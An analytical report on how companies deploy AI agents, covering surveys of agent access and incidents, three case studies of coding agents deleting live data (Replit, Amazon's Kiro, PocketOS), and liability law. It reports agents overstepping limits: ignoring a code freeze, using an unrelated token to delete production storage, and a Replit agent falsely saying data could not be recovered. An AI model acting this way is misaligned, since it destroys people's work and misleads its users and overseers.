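The case for removing approval prompts is fairly strong when the prompts are frequent and technical and an automated check replaces them. It doesn't justify giving agents wider access, because agents use broad tools when narrow ones would do, and auto mode leaves much of that access open. A company could let its invoice agent run all night without prompts but limit it to one mailbox, known suppliers and a daily spending cap. Another could have a clerk approve every action of an agent that can pay anyone from the main account. After 50 prompts, that clerk may be stopping one dangerous action in 20, even though the second company appears more cautious.

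None of these experiments varied both approval and access in a working company with its own money at risk. For now, the claim that the first company is safer rests on combining results from coding tests, simulated errands and studies of paid volunteers.

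## What companies say about the agents they buy

Surveys are the main evidence of what companies want from an agent and how much access they give it, and businesses with something to sell paid for most of them. Experiments can't measure either, though they can test what approval prompts prevent.

### How many companies run agents, and why

The broadest recent survey is by the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,719 online responses from May and June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

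Among these large companies, 40% had scaled agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. Smaller companies stayed at 22%. Rates for individual functions were lower. IT had the highest, with 12% of all respondents scaling agents there, and manufacturing had the lowest, at 3%.

About 80% of respondents said their company used AI for efficiency, such as automating work to cut costs. Growth and innovation were less common goals, except at the few companies that profit most from AI. These answers cover all AI, but people who build agents have similar reasons. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of builders wanted higher productivity, 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spend on a task, and only 12% wanted to reduce risk.

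Respondents could give more than one reason, so neither survey separates companies that want to replace staff from those that want more output. McKinsey's job figures suggest that companies plan to replace staff more often than they actually do. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% said it had. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year.

The surveys provide almost no evidence on whether companies buy agents to keep up with rivals. McKinsey reports only efficiency, growth and innovation as goals, so a manager who bought an agent because a competitor had one would have had to pick one of those or "other".

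Some buyers are becoming product builders. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their company had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. A company that builds its own agent chooses the tools and default settings as well as the permissions, and has no outside product builder to share the blame.

### Klarna's customer service

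Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, is the best-known case of a company using AI to save labour. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot powered by OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats, and Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profits (Fortune, 2024). Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, talked of shrinking the workforce to 2,000 by not replacing people who left.

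In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Gizmodo quotes him as admitting that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered.

Klarna only partly reversed course, hiring some people back while automating more work than before. It was testing a group of remote workers who could log in "in an Uber-type of setup" and who it hoped would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced workers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* adds that Klarna still expected its own workforce to shrink. By early 2026, the company said its chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

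Klarna had counted the wages it saved but not the drop in quality. Its unhappy customers could shop elsewhere, which gave it a reason to correct this. A supplier that loses money because a company's agent paid the wrong account has much less influence over that company. But Klarna's mistake was about labour and quality, so it isn't evidence that companies give agents too much access.

### Autonomy with conditions

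Many of the same buyers don't trust agents to work entirely alone. The consulting firm Capgemini's research institute surveyed 1,500 executives in 14 countries for *Rise of agentic AI* (2025). The share who trusted fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. Nearly three-quarters said human oversight was worth more than it cost, according to Sogeti, a Capgemini company.

ActuIA's *Trust, Key to Human–AI Collaboration in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that all of these executives worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue that had begun exploring agents. Their trust may have dropped because they saw agents fail, but part of the drop may reflect how many companies were just starting. ITPro's *IT leaders don’t trust AI agents yet* reports that trust grew as projects matured.

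In December 2025, Kulp (2025) reported in *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* that only 6% of more than 600 technology leaders fully trusted agents to run essential business processes from start to finish. Harvard Business Review ran the survey with Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems. The result is lower than Capgemini's earlier 27%, but the survey asked a stricter question, so trust did not necessarily fall. The most common barrier was security and privacy, which 31% named as a main challenge (Fortune, 2025).

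Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what, commissioned a survey of 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. Okta's *Survey* (2026) reports that 86% considered agents very important or critical to their strategy, while 69% said security concerns were slowing adoption. Asked whether controls on agents would affect their decisions to renew software contracts, 17% called such controls a significant requirement, and another 59% said the controls would have a strong positive influence.

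If buyers act on those answers, a software company could win customers by making its agents easier to restrict. But respondents can say that security matters without changing what they buy. Okta also asked about Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes, and 95% of respondents said such a protocol would make them more confident about deploying AI.

### How far agents go before a person steps in

The agents companies have built are better evidence of demand than what executives say they trust. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 survey respondents who said how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five.

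Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a set workflow. One agent that prepares medical insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It handles each stage by itself but can't change the order. Another agent has read-only access to live software, which it uses to investigate faults and write bug reports for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran inside a sandbox.

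Most of these agents also didn't need to respond quickly. Two-thirds of the builders who answered could tolerate delays of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams could run their agents in the background, some overnight. Gwern's argument from speed is therefore weak for much of this work.

The researchers gathered these findings between April and November 2025, mostly from people they knew or reached through events at the University of California, Berkeley. The number of steps is also a crude measure of caution, since a single step can delete a database.

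The limits may not last either. Pan and colleagues found that teams restricted their agents because reliability was the teams' biggest problem, and models have improved considerably since. If companies wanted short runs only because agents made mistakes, they will probably allow longer ones as mistakes become rarer. But Pan and colleagues think human involvement could remain a deliberate part of the design.

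### How much access companies grant

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells security for applications and AI agents. EMA asked them how their companies give agents access. Every respondent worked at an organisation with at least 1,000 employees that was using or evaluating agents, and 71% of these organisations were headquartered in North America, according to TechInformed.

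SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 48.5% of the leaders were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, and 45.5% were somewhat confident. It also gives the leaders' answers about how access worked in practice.

| How agents get access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Only what the task needs (least privilege) | 32.7% |
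| Broad standing access, reviewed periodically | 38.1% |
| Broad access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9% |
| The full permissions of whoever deployed the agent | nearly 11% |
| No consistent process | almost 9% |

At least 61% of the sample must therefore have been confident without using least privilege. Those positions don't quite contradict each other, because an executive whose agent handles everything from orders to refunds may believe it needs broad access. Randolph Barr, Cequence's own security chief, suspects such confidence usually means employees have followed a policy, not that anyone has checked what the agents can do.

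Another survey found much less confidence. In January, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for Aembit, which sells access controls (Baron, 2026). Only 17% were very confident that their agents had appropriate access, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, including 53% who agreed only "somewhat". Some respondents were giving a general opinion, since 18% reported using no agents.

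Much of the excess comes from agents that run with a person's permissions. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance, one of whom described how this happens in healthcare. An employee who is allowed to see patient records builds an agent, which has the same permissions, and shares it with a colleague who isn't allowed to see those records. The colleague can then get them by asking the agent.

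Giving an agent the same permissions as its user can also be a safeguard. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues restricted its agent to whatever the current user could access. An agent set up this way can't show users records they aren't allowed to see, though it may still have far more access than the task requires.

Narrow access also takes work to set up. In the Aembit survey, 27% of respondents said handling logins and credentials for a typical agent took at least four days of engineering time, 40% said three days or less, and the rest didn't know. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions may become "pragmatic shortcuts" when the work takes days. This supports the earlier cost model, in which buyers skip restrictions that cost them more than they save.

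The people who worry about access often aren't the ones who approve agents. In EMA's survey, chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments, and security chiefs approved 15.8%. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security executives and found that 81% were concerned about excessive access, yet 48% said their organisation put innovation before security. Employees also grant access themselves, and in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 16% of workers said they had shared logins or passwords with AI tools.

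### What counts as an incident

Several 2026 reports put the share of companies that have had trouble with agents at around half or two-thirds. Two of them are Cloud Security Alliance surveys: *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, for Zenity, and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, for Token Security. Both sponsors sell security for AI agents.

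| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% (29% with measurable impact, 36% caught before material harm) |
| CSA for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | An agent exceeding its intended permissions | 53% |
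| CSA for Zenity | The same people | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| CSA for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |

The CSA's announcements don't define "incident." Zenity gives two examples of an agent exceeding its scope: a purchasing agent that should only research vendors asks one for a quote, and a support agent that should only look up records changes them. The first might lead to only an unwanted sales call. EMA's "measurable impact" covers data exposure and financial, operational and reputational damage, without separating small losses from large ones.

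The two 65% figures are therefore different findings. More than half of EMA's 65% were near misses. In the Token Security survey, 61% reported data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% financial losses, and nobody reported an incident without material impact. Either those companies were unlucky, or many respondents didn't count harmless mistakes as incidents.

All of these figures count companies, not agents, so they rise as companies run more agents. If each agent has a 5% chance of overstepping in a given year, independently of the others, a company with 20 agents has a 64% chance that at least one will overstep that year. Nearly 40% of the organisations in EMA's survey ran more than 20 agents.

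### Why the figures lean one way

The companies that paid for these surveys profit when security managers worry about agents. Zenity, Token Security and Aembit each financed a Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey and helped write its questions, while CSA staff analysed the answers. The CSA says Strata, another identity-software company, had the same arrangement for a fourth survey. Zenity tells security leaders that its report will help them argue for more spending on agent security.

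The results can be biased without anyone having falsified the data, because sponsors can influence them by choosing the questions, and security staff hear more about an agent's failures than its successes.

Sponsors also exaggerate the results. In Zenity's survey, 8% of respondents said agents never exceed their permissions. Zenity's chief executive claimed from this that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", although only 53% reported any. The CSA found that more than half of employees use agents "regularly" at 43% of organisations, but Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents* changed "regularly" to "daily". Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* states that 31% of agent pilots were paused, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, EMA had asked respondents what happened to most of the pilots that never reached production, so the 31% is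 a share of respondents, not pilots.

Press coverage can also understate the harm. SecureWorld reports that 29% "of those" companies whose agents overstepped suffered an impact, which would be 19% of all respondents. TechInformed and Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* give 29% of all respondents, and the survey's figures add up to 65% only on that reading.

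The surveys could also undercount incidents. In EMA's survey, 47% of respondents had no central, automated list of their agents, and a company can't report what an agent did if it doesn't know the agent exists.

### What survives the discount

The claim that many companies grant agents more access than they can justify is reasonably well supported. Respondents were describing their own companies, and few security leaders would invent lax practices to please a sponsor. Even if every company that periodically reviews broad access has good reasons for granting it, about 28% of EMA's sample rarely or never reviewed broad access, gave agents the full permissions of whoever deployed them, or had no consistent process. In Okta's survey of security executives, 21% governed agents through shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions. The surveys' questions differ, and Okta also sells access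 controls, but roughly a fifth to a quarter of large companies seems a cautious estimate of how many grant unjustified access.

It is also fairly clear that most companies want a person involved in risky decisions. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier actions, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and only 13% ran agents fully autonomously. Pan and colleagues found similar restraint in a study that was not funded by a security company.

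The incident rates are the weakest evidence here. They strongly suggest that accidents aren't confined to a few careless companies, but they don't show how often agents cause serious harm or whether excess access is to blame. EMA could compare incident rates at the third of companies that use least privilege with rates at the rest, but Cequence and SecureWorld publish the figures without that comparison. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies that restrict access probably also monitor their agents more closely, so they might report more incidents while suffering less damage.

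## Accidents at companies that gave agents wide access

A detailed account of an accident can sometimes show whether narrower permissions would have prevented it, which survey counts can't do. In three cases between July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live system or its data, and enough of the people involved spoke publicly for outsiders to work out what the agent had access to and who had granted that access.

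### Replit and Jason Lemkin's database

Jason Lemkin is a venture investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he tried to build an app for that community with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests. Replit marketed itself to people with no coding skills and called itself "the safest place for vibe coding", as building software this way is known. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25-a-month plan. He expected to spend $8,000 a month and wasn't "even mad about it".

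The agent needed permission to change a database to build and test the app, but it didn't need access to live customer records. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both test and live data, so the agent could also delete live records. Lemkin hadn't chosen this arrangement or known about it, and had no setting that would have removed the agent's access to the live records. In its own account, SaaStr half accepts the blame ("Our fault?") and explains that nobody there had imagined the test and live versions would share a database.

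He tried to reduce the agent's autonomy. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change first (SFist, 2025). SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. He gave all these instructions in a chat, and none of them changed the agent's permissions. During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent then ran commands that deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

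The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. He believed it at first, then tried Replit's rollback feature and found that it worked. The Stack, a technology news site, was unsympathetic, since Replit's quick-start guide had described the rollback feature, including for databases. The site also thought "production" was a grand word for a project that Lemkin had plainly started to test Replit. Lemkin never published his full prompts, so outsiders can't check exactly what he told the agent. Nobody has reported harm to any of the executives or companies in the database, and Lemkin mainly lost time.

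Lemkin blamed Replit, and asked how anyone could use it for live work if it ignored orders and deleted databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely agreed, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Others thought buyers should protect themselves. Andrew Cornwall, a Forrester Research analyst, told TechTarget (*Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*) that software developers should never rely on AI guardrails alone, because organisations can enforce controls that professional programmers already know.

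Separate test and live databases would have prevented the deletion, and only Replit could have provided them. Masad's staff began rolling them out that weekend, and Replit now gives every published app a production database separate from its development database. Lemkin could have gotten nearly the same protection by using made-up records until the app was finished. A professional programmer might have thought of that, but Replit was selling to people who didn't program for a living.

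Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which a user can talk to the agent without letting it change the code. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

### Kiro and the outage in China

In the second case, Amazon both sold the agent and used it. The company released Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025 and encouraged its own engineers to adopt it. In mid-December, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that Kiro had contributed to the outage. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

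The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers allowed Kiro to make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, meaning everything the service runs on. That can be a reasonable way to repair a test system, which nobody is waiting to use. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the results "small but entirely foreseeable".

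Amazon calls the event extremely limited. It affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the outage. It attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role, or named set of permissions, that was broader than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue."

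These accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Both describe an engineer with overly broad permissions and an agent that could use them. In its replies, Amazon disputes what to call the cause but doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

Amazon is right about access, because Kiro couldn't have deleted the live environment, however long it ran unsupervised, if the engineer's role had not included permission to do so. Neither side has described the task in enough detail to rule out that it needed that permission, but Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" implies that nobody had meant to grant it.

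The claim that autonomy had nothing to do with the accident is much weaker. Amazon points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. So either somebody had turned those requests off, which would make autonomy part of the cause, or somebody approved the deletion, in which case the approval prompt failed as experiments would predict. Amazon doesn't say which. Its main remedy also points to autonomy, because it adds a human check by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

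Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it would rather customers blamed an engineer than Kiro. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge what they knew or what they wanted.

The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

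Reports from March 2026 cover different accidents, on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, relays CNBC's finding that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person took the action, the case isn't evidence about what agents do with wide access.

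### Whether Amazon pushed its engineers to use Kiro

There is good evidence that Amazon pressed its staff to use AI. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a memo from November 2025, a few weeks before the outage. In it, two senior executives made Kiro the recommended tool and said the company didn't plan to support additional coding tools from other companies. Amazon confirmed the memo.

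The Financial Times also reported a numerical target. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes it as a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, with managers closely tracking adoption. TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* describes it more loosely, as 80% of developers using AI for coding at least once a week. The difference may not have mattered much to engineers, since Amazon was also steering them away from most other tools.

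The pressure seems to have continued. *That doesn't sound very healthy* (Roytburg, May 2026) relayed reports that some Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard. Amazon had told them that usage wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway.

None of this shows that a target caused the December outage. The target counted use, not autonomy, so an engineer could meet it and still approve each command. It could have led someone to give Kiro a job they would otherwise have done by hand, but nobody has reported this. If it did, the demand for the agent came from managers who were also trying to sell it.

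A narrower role would have prevented the outage. A second approver probably would have too, if that person had read the request. Amazon could have made either change by itself, since it built the agent, employed the engineer, set the permissions and ran the service. The agent, Kiro, relies largely on technology from Anthropic, the only other company that had a part in it.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

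On Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted data that PocketOS kept with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Some reports, such as Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), date the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

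Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how it happened.

1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a set of credentials that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
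4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway did so immediately, without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

The task didn't require this access, but it's harder to say who granted it. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete storage, that Railway gave no warning, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He therefore granted more access than he realized, by creating a token with powers he didn't want and leaving it in a file the agent could read. A company that listed its agent's permissions by looking at Cursor's settings would have missed this one.

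Railway accepts part of the blame. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes on the company's behalf that the token had the widest access available, across Crane's whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane complains that Railway's tokens aren't limited at all and that each one effectively gives full administrator rights.

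Railway's narrower tokens mostly limit where a token works, either in one workspace or in one project and environment. Crane wanted limits on what a token can do, so that one made for domains could change only domains. Even with a token limited to his live project, the agent might still have been able to delete the live storage. Railway did offer finer permissions, but through a login system designed for outside apps.

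This accident did the most harm to people who had no part in choosing the agent. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed.

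On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway had kept separate off-site copies for disaster recovery. But for more than 30 hours after the deletion, it couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything, and the recovery came too late for rental firms that had lost business that Saturday.

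Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He stressed that he had paid for the best model on sale and had written safety rules into the project's configuration. Neither those rules nor Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands stopped the deletion. He concluded that written rules for a model are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. Lemkin's eleven warnings support this conclusion. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

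Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is hard to judge how much autonomy contributed to the accident. If Cursor did ask, the prompt would have shown a long web request with "volumeDelete" in the middle, which a tired programmer might have missed.

A delay before permanent deletion would have prevented most of the harm. Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, and it extended that delay to requests from software within days of the accident. Only Railway could have made that change, but Crane could have protected himself by copying the database every night to a different provider, which would have reduced the gap in his data from three months to a day. Railway did warn in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane says the warning was buried.

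Railway had its own commercial interest in agents. Crane says Railway promoted a new way to connect AI agents to its service the day before the accident. Abdelwahab describes that connection as safer than the older route Crane's agent took, because its tokens expire quickly and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. But Railway had left the older route open, and agents could find it.

### Comparing the three accidents

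| | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an app | Make changes to a live AWS service | Routine work on a test system |
| Access beyond the task | The live database | Probably the power to delete the live environment | The power to delete live storage |
| Who granted it | Replit, through its design | Amazon, through the engineer's role | Crane, without knowing it, with a token from Railway |
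| Who was hurt | Lemkin | Possibly AWS customers in one Chinese region | Car-rental firms and their customers |
| What came back | The database, by rollback | The service, after 13 hours | The data, after about three days |
| Whom the parties blamed | Lemkin and Replit both blamed Replit | Amazon blamed the engineer's access; its employees blamed unsupervised use of AI | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway blamed its own design and the agent |
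| Change that would have prevented most of the harm | Separate test and live databases | A narrower role or a second approver | A delay before permanent deletion |
| Who could have made it | Replit | Amazon | Railway |

In all three cases the agent probably had more access than its task needed, but Amazon was the only buyer with full control over that access. Lemkin couldn't separate the databases, and Crane couldn't create the kind of token he wanted. Excess access in an accident therefore doesn't always mean that the buyer chose to grant too much.

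Most of these fixes would also have left the agents just as autonomous. Lemkin could have let Replit's agent run all night on a test database. A 48-hour delay on deletions means Railway stores the data for two more days, but it doesn't slow an agent down. Of the changes in the table, only requiring a second approver would have made an agent wait. The cases are therefore much better evidence against wide access than against long unsupervised runs.

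Narrow permissions aren't a complete defence, because an agent can sometimes reach systems beyond the access a company grants. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems.

Replit started separating databases within days of the accidents becoming public, and Railway took about as long to start delaying deletions. That suggests the changes would never have taken much work. Crane says customers had been asking Railway for tokens with more limited permissions for years. If a company already knows about an easy safeguard but adds it only after a public accident, it probably wasn't losing many customers without it.

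The two outside customers also stayed enthusiastic about agents after their accidents. Lemkin was using Replit again by 19 July, the day after he announced the deletion, and later predicted that such tools would be "awesome" within six to nine months. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane was still "bullish" on the technology five days after his accident. They are only two people, and both run software businesses, so they may not be typical of buyers.

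### What case reports cannot show

Similar reports have kept coming. Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. These cases show that the problem didn't end with the models of 2025, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many agents work on live systems without incident. For example, 20 reported deletions in a year would amount to one in a million if companies gave agents access to live systems 20 million times that year, but one in a thousand if they did so 20,000 times.

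The true number of accidents is also unknown. Lemkin and Crane had social media audiences and a reason to complain, but an employee who lets an agent delete a shared folder and quickly restores it is unlikely to tell anyone. Large companies also publish few of their failures. The Stack counted only about one full public post-mortem a year from AWS, and the December outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper. Surveys catch some of the hidden cases, but their incident rates also have problems.

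Case reports also don't show whether human staff do better. People delete live databases too, but this rarely makes the news unless the company is famous. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that others could check. A bug in ordinary automation software, not an AI agent, caused Amazon's worst recent outage, which took down AWS services for 15 hours in October 2025 and disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and permissions and count the harmful mistakes per task. It would also measure how quickly each notices a mistake, since a person who has just deleted the wrong thing will usually stop and ask for help. Abdelwahab thinks an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.

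Many accidents are hard to classify as either human or AI error. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was updating a website with Claude Code. He had made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, so the automation couldn't distinguish the live site from duplicates that were safe to delete, and the agent erased the live site along with years of course data. AWS support helped him recover it. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish, he had removed checks that should have caught the mistake. A person working alone could have made the same set-up mistake, but might have noticed it before deleting anything.

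A separate copy of a database seems like an easy and obvious precaution once the database is gone, but a company has to choose among dozens of precautions before it knows which one it will need. The delay at Railway is justified even without that knowledge because it is such a small burden. A second approver for every change to a live system is harder to justify from one outage that, according to Amazon, no customer asked about.

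The agents' own explanations are the least reliable part of the record, although the press quoted them widely. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. Crane published his agent's apology as a confession. When asked why it did something, a language model produces a plausible account from the text in its context, and that account may not match what led to the action.

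## Who answers in law and contract

A car-rental firm that lost business when PocketOS's coding agent deleted its bookings would have to sue PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and show why that company owes it money. It can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person and owns nothing. American judges would mostly decide such a case with doctrines developed for careless people and faulty goods, which vary in detail by state. Few cases about AI agents have reached a judgment, so lawyers are still largely predicting how those doctrines will apply.

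### An agent is not an employee

If a clerk carelessly pays the wrong account, the employer is liable, even if it hired and supervised the clerk well. This rule, vicarious liability, covers what employees do in the course of their jobs. Brooke Johnson forecasts that companies will answer for their AI agents as they do for their employees, which would extend the rule to software.

The extension is awkward because vicarious liability makes the employer pay for a wrong the clerk committed, and software can't commit a legal wrong, since it owes nobody a duty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that judges often follow, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, a company is responsible for how it uses its agent, as it is for how it uses a forklift, and the victim normally has to show that the company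 itself was careless.

A company that replaces a clerk with an agent could therefore reduce its legal exposure. It would be automatically liable for the clerk's mistake, but it is liable for the agent's only if somebody proves that the company chose, configured or supervised the agent badly. Judges could avoid this odd result by treating agents like employees, but they would have to stretch the doctrine. In some cases, the company bears the loss under its contracts anyway. For example, a company whose agent pays a fraudster usually still owes the real supplier, whoever was at fault.

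### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a loss. American judges often assess carelessness with a test Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under that test, the owner was careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

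This is the calculation from the earlier cost model, with everyone's losses counted. In that example, narrowing an agent's access prevented $45 of expected loss per action, so a buyer who skipped it would be careless whether it cost $2 or $10. A $5 human review by a tester who had already seen 50 prompts prevented only $2.50 of loss. On those numbers, a judge could fault a buyer for granting wide access but not for removing a tired reviewer.

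Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a buyer already has a weak defence in claiming that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. So many companies have published accounts of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions that anyone deploying one ought to know the danger. A victim has to show only that this kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which they cite, a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded. He won because burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps by a manhole, even though nobody had expected an explosion.

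Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They also think directors ought to know about agents that staff use without permission. They have a reason to stress the gap in current arrangements because they are promoting a legal registry for AI agents that would fill it. They also rely heavily on Australian and English law, but their basic point about foreseeability also holds in the United States, and it gets stronger with each accident that becomes public.

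Proving what an agent did may be harder. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, describes an exercise in which executives worked through a crisis at an invented company. The audit trails were too thin to reconstruct the agent's actions. She also cites the security firm Manifold's public list of 59 agent incidents, which took a median of 70 days to come to light. By then, a company may have deleted its logs.

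Negligence law also often excludes the kind of loss office agents cause. In most American states, a victim who suffers only financial loss, with no injury or damaged property, can't recover it from a careless stranger. The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS and could sue under it, but a traveller who missed a meeting because there was no car would probably get nothing from the companies that built the agent. This rule leaves a large share of the losses with third parties, even if everyone agrees that the buyer was careless.

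### Handing over the keys

Negligent entrustment makes people liable for handing a dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is unfit to use it. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. A company that gives its bank login to an unreliable agent seems to be doing something similar, although the unfit user is software and a login isn't the sort of physical object the older cases involved.

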